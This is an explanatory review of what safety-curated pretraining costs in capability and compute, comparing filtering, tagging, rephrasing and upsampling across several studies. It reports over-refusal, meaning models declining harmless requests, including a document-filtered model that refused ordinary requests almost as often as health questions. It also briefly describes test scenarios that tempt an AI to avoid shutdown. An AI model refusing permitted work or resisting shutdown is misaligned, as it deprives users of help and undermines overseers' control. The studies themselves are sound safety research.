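# What safety-curated pretraining costs in capability and compute, and how the cost affects its adoption

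## How pretraining text is curated for safety, and the four kinds of cost

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and then train it further to act as an assistant that answers some questions and declines others. Most safety work has gone into that later training. Safety-curated pretraining starts earlier, with the pretraining text. The developer removes harmful documents, marks them, has them rewritten, or adds documents that show good behaviour.

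Interest in curating pretraining text for safety has grown because safety training after pretraining tends to be shallow. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that such training often changes only the first few tokens of a response, and that further training on harmless data can undo it. But curation has its own costs, which affect whether developers adopt it.

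### The stages of training

In pretraining, software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce its errors. This stage usually takes most of the compute and data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, whereas large commercial developers use trillions of tokens.

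Midtraining, or annealing, comes next. O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on another 50 billion tokens, using a mix with more instructional and specialist text, and reset the learning rate, which controls how much each error changes the parameters. The task is still next-token prediction.

Post-training covers everything after pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used a typical two-step recipe on models of the same size. The first step, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate 2.15 million example conversations. The second, direct preference optimisation, used pairs of answers and made the better answer in each pair more probable. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The fine-tuning step in *Alignment Pretraining*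 used about 4 billion tokens, under 1% of what the model had already seen. A developer who dislikes the result can rerun that step with far less compute than repeating pretraining would take.

Curation does not replace post-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes filtering the pretraining corpus and then training the model separately for safety with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

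### What loss and benchmark scores measure

Loss is the average error in predicting the next token. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69; if it was one tenth, the loss is 2.30. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss is roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05. By that rule, a change to the data that raised loss by 1% would cancel the benefit of about 18% of the compute. Later researchers have fitted different exponents, so the 18% figure is only a rough guide.

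Benchmarks test abilities more directly. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and LAMBADA tests whether it can predict the last word of a passage, which requires following the whole passage. Scores should be compared with what a model could get without the ability being tested. Guessing among four options yields 25%, and shortcuts can yield far more. On WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of biology relevant to weapons, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

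A single average score is not enough to evaluate a curated model, because the developer wants some scores to fall. The forget set holds the abilities a filter should remove, and the retain set holds those it should leave intact. O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU, reporting scores on 53 subjects far from their filter's target separately from scores on high school and college biology, which are close to the target but which they wanted to keep.

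### Estimating compute

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of them a single addition or multiplication. To process one token, the network multiplies each parameter by a number derived from the text so far and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter. Running a model over text in this way, without changing it, is a forward pass:

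forward pass ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Training needs a backward pass as well, to work out how each parameter should change. It involves two calculations of about the same size as the forward pass, one that carries the error back through the layers of the network and one that turns it into corrections to the parameters. So it costs about 4 × parameters × tokens, and the sum is:

training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

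Kaplan and colleagues set out this estimate in 2020, and it has become standard. *Transformer Math*, a guide by the open research group EleutherAI, gives the same split, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the compute for the backward pass at twice that for the forward pass. The European Commission's worked example also matches the estimate. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the example gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which is six times the product of parameters and tokens.

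Real training runs use more compute than the formula predicts. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, the formula gives 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, but O'Brien and colleagues measured 3.1 × 10²², which corresponds to a multiplier of 8.32 instead of 6. The main reason is a memory-saving technique that repeats parts of the forward pass. (Their appendix also mistakenly gives the backward pass as 2 × parameters × tokens, which would make the total multiplier 4 instead of 6.) The formula also underestimates compute for small models that process long stretches of text, because it omits the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives correction terms that shrink as the model grows.

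The difference between the two formulas matters because scoring text for harm takes only a forward pass. A classifier as large as the model being trained would add a third to the training compute if run over the entire corpus, and a classifier a hundredth of that size would add a three-hundredth.

### One harmful page, four treatments

Suppose the corpus contains a forum post that explains how to scam elderly people out of their savings by phone. The post includes a script and expresses much contempt for the victims.

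A developer who filters will try to detect the post and drop it. The pipeline of O'Brien and colleagues targets biology, but its design would carry over to fraud. It first checks documents against a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, over 90% of the corpus, pass without further checks. The rest go to a small classifier, which estimates the probability that a document is of the unwanted kind, and the pipeline removes those above a threshold. The share removed depends heavily on the settings. The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of the midtraining documents, compared with 4.96% when combined with a strict classifier and 2.02% with a laxer one. The blocklist includes terms as broad as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". The developer then has to replace the removed text, or the model trains on less text than the one it is compared with. Tice and colleagues,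 who filtered out discussion of AI, repeated some documents to bring the remaining 453.5 billion tokens up to 500 billion.

Filtering can also work on single tokens. The document stays in the corpus, but training leaves the offending tokens out of the loss. *DETER* (2026), a paper on making models hard to retrain for harmful uses, credits Rathi and Radford with showing that this improves the balance between the capabilities a model keeps and those it loses.

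Tagging keeps the post in full. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and inserted a special token, meaning "potentially unsafe content", only in the unsafe ones, at random positions amounting to 5% of the text. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, and so learns which text tends to attract it. While the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure keeps several candidate continuations, checks how probable the tag would be after each, discards the half where the tag is most probable, and picks among the rest by ordinary likelihood. This extra checking happens with every answer, so tagging is the only method here that can also add to the cost of running the model.

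Rephrasing replaces the post with a new version. Maini and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter language model rewrite harmful pages in styles ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures, keeping the facts and explaining the harm. In one example, a web page offering a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent tells a child what the picture shows and why people did it. The fraud post might become a talk for pensioners on how such calls work. For the worst pages, those scored 4 or 5, they instead produced dialogues in which one speaker asks for help with the harmful act and the other politely refuses, along with short moral lessons based on those dialogues. Both keep little of the original information, so they are closer to added text than to rephrasing.

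With upsampling, the developer leaves the post unchanged and relies on the influence of other kinds of documents added to the training data. Tice and colleagues generated news articles, research papers, stories and textbook chapters in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice, acts well, and has reasons for avoiding the alternative. These documents made up about 1% of the training tokens. The developer doesn't have to find the post or add documents that mention telephone fraud.

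### Knowledge and propensity

The forum post contains the script and the reasons it works. It also shows someone cheerfully helping with fraud, and a model that learns to imitate enough text like this may become more likely to help. Knowledge here covers facts, such as how a pathogen spreads. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as complying with a harmful request or deceiving.

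Researchers came to stress the difference between what a model knows and whether it complies with harmful requests because their results seemed to conflict. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology text and got models that lacked the knowledge and were slow to reacquire it. Maini and colleagues trained a model on only the safest pages, and it complied with harmful requests more often than one trained on everything. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves a model little to rebuild from. They suggest that compliance, however, requires no particular facts, and that a model may have to see some harmful text to recognise what it should refuse.

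They offer this as speculation. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude similarly from a wider survey that filtering gives durable protection for whole fields of science, but not for propensities or niche scientific topics. The two papers share their lead authors, so the second adds less support than an independent paper would. The survey also reports that a filter meant to remove harmful knowledge was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. It does not settle how well filtering works where harmful and useful knowledge are closely linked, as in attacking and defending computer systems.

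Researchers also test knowledge and propensity differently. For knowledge, they set questions with right answers, then retrain the model on the missing material and measure how fast its scores recover. For propensity, they often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. Tice and colleagues instead wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, and made the bad one tempting (it might let an AI avoid being shut down, for example). They averaged the model's choices over eight wordings of the prompt because wording alone can shift the answer. Success on one kind of test is weak evidence of success on the other. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked the biology knowledge that had been filtered out, but they were as willing to answer as before, and answered well once a prompt supplied the relevant passage.

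### The four costs

The first cost developers ask about is lost capability. A filter that removes vaccine papers along with dangerous ones also removes useful biology, and even a filter that makes no mistakes removes text that would have taught the model something about grammar, reasoning or chemistry. The usual measures are loss and benchmark scores on the retain set. These miss whatever the benchmarks don't cover, a weakness O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge in their own work.

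Processing the text also takes compute, because classifiers must score it and language models must rewrite it or generate the additions. The amount varies a great deal with the method. For the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, it was less than 1% of the training compute.

Testing whether the filter worked takes far more compute than running it. The clean test is an ablation, a training run that differs from a baseline only in the curated text, and for pretraining this means training another model from scratch. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long run, and may then have to start over. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, names the compute they need as the main limitation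 of data curation and safety training, compared with safeguards that need no training, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs. This is true of the experiments, but much less so of the filtering itself.

Side effects are unwanted changes in behaviour. The best known is over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Maini and colleagues tested for it with 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. A second model graded each answer as helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and the last two count as over-refusal. They describe a modest effect in the paper's introduction but none in the section that reports the test, which is the better guide to the outcome. Classifiers also have biases, so a filter can remove some groups' speech more readily than others'.

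Together, these costs make up the safety tax, which is what a developer gives up in capability, compute or effort to use a safety method. The size of the tax matters because a company that accepts a weaker model or a later release may lose customers to rivals that do not, while much of the benefit of a safer model goes to people who are not its customers. Other things equal, the company will prefer the method with the smaller tax. This argument is based on incentives, not on findings about what companies have done, but researchers in the field plainly write with it in mind. Tice and colleagues stress that their method only adds documents to an existing mix. Casper and colleagues want cheaper and more accurate filters to make filtering "more competitive".

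Lower costs alone may not lead more developers to adopt safety-curated pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, warns that better methods will not spread without stronger incentives and accountability. It also proposes that developers share pretraining filters for material such as child sexual abuse imagery and bioweapon protocols, on the grounds that filters are easy to share and no developer gains from having such content. Sharing would spread the cost of building and testing a filter over many companies, but it would not reduce the capability that each model loses from filtering. That loss hardly matters for abuse imagery, but it could matter for biology if the shared filter were as broad as a blocklist that includes "inactivated vaccine".

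## Measuring what filtering costs in loss and benchmark scores

Researchers have compared models trained on filtered text with otherwise identical models trained on all of it. They mostly find that filtering hurts performance on subjects close to the filtered topic but preserves abilities far from it. The evidence about nearby subjects is stronger, because the losses there are large enough to detect. Most of these experiments would have missed a one-point drop in general benchmark scores, which could take a good deal of compute to recover.

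Earlier work found drawbacks to filtering out toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues cite Welbl and colleagues' *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) among the papers showing that filters degrade a dataset and carry cultural biases. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points to another problem, described in Longpre and colleagues' *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). Filtering out toxic text makes a model produce less of it, but also makes the model harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. Technical knowledge is concentrated in fewer documents than toxicity is, so filtering it out might do less harm to the model.

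### Four filters for biothreat text

O'Brien and colleagues varied the filter separately in pretraining and midtraining. At each stage they used either the blocklist alone or the blocklist followed by the classifier, which restores blocked documents that look harmless. They compared the four resulting models with an unfiltered one, all with 6.9 billion parameters. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

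To keep the number of tokens equal, they ran the filtered models through slightly more than one pass of their corpus. Where they used the classifier in midtraining, they also filled the gaps with further documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same. All scores are percentages:

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Biothreat average | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | General average |
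|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.66 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 | 56.05 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 29.90 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 | 55.53 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 30.38 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 | 57.88 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 30.50 | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 | 57.37 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 30.97 | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 | 56.22 |

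The biothreat column averages two versions of WMDP-Bio, and guessing would score about 25% on each. The unfiltered model scored 14.7 points above guessing, and the filters removed 59% to 67% of that margin.

The abstract reports no observed degradation of unrelated capabilities, but the appendix shows that using the blocklist alone at both stages lowered the general average by less than a percentage point. The clearest sign of a cost is on MMLU, where both models that had the blocklist alone in midtraining scored about 1.7 points below the unfiltered model. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance in which questions were included would rarely produce a gap that large.

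Part of the fall in the MMLU score may come from subjects close to the filter's target, but only four of the 57 subjects fit that description (virology, medical genetics, and high school and college biology). If all subjects counted equally, scores on those four would have to fall by about 24 points on average to explain the whole change.

### Why a filtered model can score higher

Three of the four filtered models beat the unfiltered one on the general average. The best scored 1.83 points higher, but 1.74 of those points come from LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word. Without LAMBADA, the filtered models range from 0.8 points below the unfiltered model to 0.2 above it.

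Removing biology papers has no obvious connection with predicting the last word of a story. The gain also doesn't increase with the amount of text removed. The LAMBADA score was 47.08% with no filtering. With the same pretraining filter, it was 54.05% after the milder midtraining filter and 47.29% after the stricter one. The replacement documents may have helped, since the milder mix had new text added as well as text removed. The difference may instead come from random variation between training runs. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data, end up with somewhat different scores.

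A filtered model can improve because other text replaces what was removed. If a developer removes a fifth of the corpus and keeps the number of training tokens fixed, the model sees 25% more of everything else. This benefits a developer who has text to spare. Comparing the filtered model with an unfiltered one therefore measures the value of the removed text minus the value of whatever replaced it.

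The averages are too imprecise to show whether filtering lowers scores by a point. Each benchmark is a sample of questions, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. PIQA has about 1,800 questions, which gives its score a standard error of one point. For the difference between two models' averages across the four benchmarks, the 95% margin of error from sampling alone is roughly one point either way, or a little less because both models answer the same questions. Scores also vary between training runs, and O'Brien and colleagues trained only one model per setting. Their results rule out a collapse in general ability but are consistent with either no drop or a drop of about a point.

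### Removing tokens instead of documents

Much of what a document filter removes is harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a precision of 44% for O'Brien and colleagues' biology classifier when set to catch 98% of the target documents. At that precision, more than half of the flagged documents are false alarms.

Even a correctly flagged document may be mostly harmless. Rathi and Radford studied this by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents in a corpus of educational web pages, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so a document filter also leaves in a good deal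 of medicine. One article in their data is about hydroponic farming and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing, and a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article.

They therefore trained a small classifier to label each token, and tried two ways of using the labels. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Removal takes out more knowledge but leaves gaps in the text.

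Comparing filters at a single setting can mislead, because a stricter setting removes more of both the unwanted text and the text the developer wants to keep. Rathi and Radford varied the classifier's threshold so that it removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. Plotting each model's loss on medical text against its loss on biology text gives a trade-off curve for each filter. Throughout the curve, the token filter raised loss on biology text less for the same increase in loss on medical text.

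The trained models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. On MMLU's non-medical subjects, they showed no noticeable loss except in biology, where scores fell slightly with token filtering. The filtered models were also very slightly worse on everyday instructions, in a comparison that used one seed.

Document filtering also left the model poor at learning which questions to refuse, a problem that ordinary benchmarks would not detect. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model trained with token removal learned the distinction better than the unfiltered model did.

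### Converting loss into compute

Small differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford convert them into compute. They first train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot loss against training compute, which gives a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. For each filtered model, they then find the point on that line with the same loss:

effective compute slowdown = compute used by the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

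For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown on medical text was about 30 times with document filtering and more than 7,000 times with token removal. The model trained with token removal predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

These ratios look large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss is roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss about 19% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to one about 56% higher. The 7,000-fold figure probably also depends on extrapolation. If training tokens grew in proportion to parameters, as is usual in such experiments, the largest model used about 900 times the compute of the smallest, so a ratio of 7,000 requires extending the line well below the smallest unfiltered model. This extrapolation affects the exact ratio but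 not the ranking of the two filters.

The same conversion makes small increases in loss on retained text look more serious. A rise from 2.50 to 2.52 probably wouldn't show up on benchmarks, but by this rule it cancels the benefit of about 15% of the training compute, which is a large expense for a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run.

### Losses in neighbouring subjects

The experiments in *DETER* give a second look at both kinds of filter, again with medicine as the target and biology as the neighbour. The largest models had about 1 billion parameters. Since models this small often score near chance on multiple-choice tests, the measure was the loss on the text of the correct answer, which can show a change before the model starts picking different options. These are the increases over an unfiltered model of the same size, for the largest models:

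| Filter | Medical questions | Biology questions | Other MMLU subjects | Retained web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | +0.06 |

Both filters did about a third as much damage to biology as to medicine. At the three smaller sizes the proportion was between 24% and 35%, and it was nearly the same for the two filters at each size. This suggests that the small loss in biology on Rathi and Radford's multiple-choice tests understates the damage. It doesn't refute their trade-off curve, because *DETER* has only one setting of each filter at each size and uses questions, whereas their curve is based on running text. A developer who needs a model to be good at biology will probably lose some of that ability by removing medicine.

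The last column illustrates how the result depends on whether filtered text is replaced. With document filtering, the model's loss on retained web text fell slightly, probably because its fixed number of training tokens now included more such text. Token filtering leaves the placeholders in the text without adding other training tokens to make up for them, so the model probably learned from fewer tokens, and its loss rose by 0.06. If the starting loss was around 2.8, the rough rule makes that increase equivalent to losing about a third of the training compute. The token filter was also fairly strict at this size, filtering 20% of tokens.

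How much filtering harms a model's knowledge of other subjects depends on how broad the filter is. Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Their weak filter dropped only the biology articles, while their strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. They report loss on the fields closest to biology separately from loss on general knowledge, since an average over all subjects could hide damage to a few. They also tested a method that keeps the biology articles but confines what the model learns from them to a dedicated set of parameters, which are then deleted. For the same loss on retained subjects, this method removed more biology than either filter, but it slowed training on general knowledge by 6%.

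Researchers know to test for damage in biology and medicine because these fields are obviously close to the filtered material. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether filtering one domain can have substantial unintended effects on abilities in another. The general benchmarks in these studies would detect even a large effect only if they happened to cover the affected ability.

### Weapons text, discussion of AI, and viral proteins

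*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's test of a filter that removes text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six ways of detecting this text and chose a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. A much larger model, prompted with a description of the forbidden content, did slightly better on synthetic test documents. But when they added it as a second step, the trained model scored slightly higher on weapons questions. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. A classifier's accuracy on its own test set is therefore an unreliable guide to how the filter will perform.

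They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool of text so that the two datasets were the same size and no text was repeated. With filtering, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an error of 0.4 points on each figure. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. They found no significant drop in MMLU, prose, code, or harmless chemistry and biology. The results for mathematics were noisier, with losses at some filtering thresholds and gains at others.

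This is encouraging, since an overly broad weapons filter should do most of its damage in chemistry and biology. But the report describes the model only as medium-sized and doesn't give the share of text removed. Chen and colleagues also chose which threshold to highlight after seeing the scores at several thresholds, which tends to make the chosen one look a little better than it is. A model with so little knowledge of weapons may also have too little knowledge of advanced biology for a test to show a loss.

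Tice and colleagues instead filtered out ordinary discussion of AI systems, including stories about evil ones. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. They replaced the flagged text by sampling again from the rest. After identical post-training, the model trained on unfiltered data averaged 0.49 on seven benchmarks, and the model trained on filtered data averaged 0.48. Scores on MMLU and a test of school mathematics were unchanged. Half of the difference comes from CUTE, a test of how well models handle the letters within words, where the score fell from 0.33 to 0.28.

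Training on less text about AI seems unlikely to make a model worse at spelling. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to train with several seeds, so they can't say how much the scores would vary. But they cite recent work suggesting that training is surprisingly stable from seed to seed. If so, the small difference might be real, and the repeated text could be one cause. The result gives little reason to expect a large drop in capability from removing almost a tenth of the corpus.

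The most careful statistical claim about retained ability comes from protein language models, which learn to predict the amino acids in proteins much as other language models predict words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters after removing viral proteins from the data. The broadest filter removed 4.8% of the entries. Loss on viral proteins rose clearly, while loss on other proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's.

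Maiwald and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a stated margin. Most researchers instead look for a significant difference and report no degradation if they find none, but an experiment can also find none because it is too noisy. With 3,000 non-viral proteins, Maiwald and colleagues could rule out a change of more than 0.02 in either direction. On a second task, predicting the effects of mutations, the models with and without viral data improved almost equally on non-viral proteins as they got larger. On a third, predicting which parts of a protein touch, two of the larger filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered ones.

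The equivalence test covers variation between proteins but not between training runs, since there was again only one model per setting. Proteins are also unusually easy to filter. A database records which organism each protein comes from, so the developer can find the viral ones without guessing, and removing them doesn't also remove useful text on other subjects. The results support the idea that removing a well-separated topic barely reduces capability elsewhere, but they can't show that biothreat text on the web is equally well separated.

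### Whether the cost grows with scale

All the text models of published size in these studies are far smaller than commercial models, so the trend with size matters more than any single result. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters with and without data on topics such as virology and cybersecurity. As model size increased, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed topics and stayed small on the retained ones. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering removes more of the target ability in larger models.

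The loss was small but not zero in a separate test on children's stories, where Roland and colleagues removed some topics and measured performance on the rest. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 96% of its training, so filtering was equivalent to losing about 4% of the training compute. On one of the removed topics, the figure was 65%.

Filtering may cost more at larger scales, though. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tests filters meant to improve quality, in a setting where compute is plentiful and text is scarce. With enough compute, training on the full pool beat every filter tested, even though filtering helped when compute was short. This is probably because a small training run uses only part of the available text, so a filter changes which part it uses, while a very large run would use all of it and loses whatever the filter removes.

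Filters for dangerous topics usually remove much less text than quality filters do, so the effect should be weaker for them. But almost every experiment above had spare text or needed to repeat only a little of it, which favours the filter. A developer who is running out of good text in a technical field may lose more performance by removing some of it than these experiments suggest.

### A checklist for claims of no degradation

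A developer who reports that filtering caused no degradation should be able to answer these questions:

- How many training runs were there per setting? Error bars over questions or prompt wordings say nothing about variation between runs. With a single run, a developer can at least compare several late checkpoints, or repeat a smaller version of the experiment with different seeds.
- What replaced the removed text? Fresh text from a larger pool is the most favourable case. It is a fair test only if the developer will also have such a pool for the final model.
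- How much text did the model see more than once? Repeating a tenth of a corpus once is unlikely to matter much. Repeating a small specialist collection many times may, and a figure for the whole corpus would not reveal it.
- How far above chance was the unfiltered model on each benchmark? A score of 27% on a four-option test can hardly fall. If a model is too weak for the benchmark, its loss on the correct answers is more informative.
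- Did the tests include subjects right next to the filtered topic, with separate scores? For a biothreat filter these would include immunology, microbiology and vaccine design. For a filter on cyberattacks, they would include finding and fixing security flaws.
- How large a loss could the experiment have missed? The best answer is a margin in loss, converted into compute. If the margin is worth 15% of a training run, "no significant degradation" still leaves room for a cost that would matter to the people paying for the run.

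## Measuring what tagging, rephrasing and added text cost in capability

Results from small models suggest that rephrasing reduces capability less than filtering does, as one would expect, because it keeps most of the information that a filter would remove. Tagging should have the same advantage for the same reason, but researchers have hardly measured its effect on capability. Upsampling removes nothing, but when Tice and colleagues added about 1% of documents describing well-behaved AI systems, average benchmark scores fell further than when they filtered out almost a tenth of the corpus.

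### Conditional training, the origin of tagging

The harmfulness tag is based on conditional training, in which a developer marks text with tokens that describe it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied this to pretraining. They split each document into short segments (sentences in prose, lines in code) and scored each one automatically. They put a control token meaning "good" before segments that reached a threshold and one meaning "bad" before the rest. The model trained on the marked text in the ordinary way and so learned what kind of text follows each token. To get good text from the finished model, the user starts generation with the "good" token. Marking segments worked much better than marking whole documents.

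They tried this on three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information, and writing Python that follows a standard style guide. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. For comparison, they also trained models with ordinary pretraining, with filtering, and with three methods that change the loss.

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the model's output about 13-fold, from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. The score is the probability, according to a classifier, that the text is toxic. The same classifier had labelled the training text, so the model may partly have learned the classifier's quirks.

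To measure capability, they first checked how closely each small model's predictions resembled those of GPT-3, a far larger model. They drew 4,096 samples of text from GPT-3 and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to each:

distance from GPT-3 ≈ average of ln(GPT-3's probability ÷ the small model's probability)

On toxicity, conditional training beat every other safety method on both this distance and the toxicity score. On the other two tasks, personal information and code, no method beat it on both measures, and filtering had the largest capability penalty. For personal information, a likely reason is that the detector also counted names of people, places and organisations. A filter built on it would remove a good deal of news and history, so it would be much less selective than a filter for biothreat text.

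Measuring distance from GPT-3 favours models trained the way GPT-3 was, so Korbak and colleagues also ran standard capability tests. For the toxicity and personal information tasks, conditional training scored slightly above ordinary training on LAMBADA and came closest to ordinary training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for which they fine-tuned each model separately. On HumanEval, where the model writes short Python functions that must pass tests, the safety methods mostly scored below ordinary training. Only filtering matched it, and only when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training did no better than filtering or two of the loss-changing methods.

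The abstract's claim that conditional training maintains performance on downstream tasks therefore holds for prose but not for code. The methods that matched or beat it on code add no tokens to the text, so putting a control token before every line may be harmful, though this is a guess. The ranking of methods on code also depends on the measure. Filtering looked most damaging when measured by distance from a coding model related to GPT-3, but it did best at solving problems.

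We can infer little from models this small about how much capability a commercial model would lose. However, Korbak and colleagues point to later work on PaLM 2, a much larger Google model, where adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data gave good results on toxicity. Marking less of the text should also reduce any disruption from the tokens.

### Benchmark scores with rephrased and refusal text

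Maini and colleagues combined tagging with rewritten text in SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They left pages with a harm score of 0 unchanged, used a model to rewrite those scored 1 to 3, and turned the rest into refusal dialogues and moral lessons. Each page's score was the higher of two classifiers' scores, which catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones. A strict classifier does less damage here than in a filter, because a harmless page that is flagged loses its original wording but keeps most of its facts.

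Maini and colleagues compared four training sets on nine benchmarks. The second column gives the score expected from guessing, and all figures are percentages:

| Benchmark | Guessing | Raw data | Safest text only | With rephrasing | With refusal and moral text too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 45.1 | 46.4 | 46.9 | 45.8 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 76.0 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
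| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 20.9 | 20.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| PIQA | 50 | 77.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 0 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 57.5 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 60.6 |
| MMLU | 25 | 27.4 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
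| Average | 24 | 42.8 | 42.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |

The averages differ by at most 0.8 points, less than the sampling error of about one point, so the table doesn't show an overall loss or gain. But it rules out a large drop in easier abilities, such as elementary science and everyday physical reasoning.

The harder benchmarks give little evidence about whether rephrasing reduces capability. Every model scored about what guessing would give on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. On MMLU, the raw-data model scored only 2.4 points above guessing, so its score could hardly fall. A developer whose model scores 80% or 90% on MMLU learns almost nothing from these rows about how rephrasing would affect it.

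The drop on GSM8K from 7.0% to 4.7% looks worse because it is a third of the score. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so the raw-data model solved about 92 of them and the final model about 62. If the only source of chance were which questions were sampled, a gap this large would appear only about once in 80 comparisons. But the table covers nine benchmarks and three treatments, so there are many opportunities for such a gap to appear by chance, and the scores are reported without any measure of how much they vary between training runs.

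Scores on TriviaQA, the most direct test of factual recall in the table, were 2.2 points lower with the safest pages plus rephrased text than with raw data, even though rephrasing is meant to keep the facts. The test has more than 10,000 questions, so the difference is well outside the sampling error. The rewriting model may drop names and dates while it explains why the content is harmful. In the lynching postcard example, the original includes the city and the year, but the published part of the rewritten conversation includes neither.

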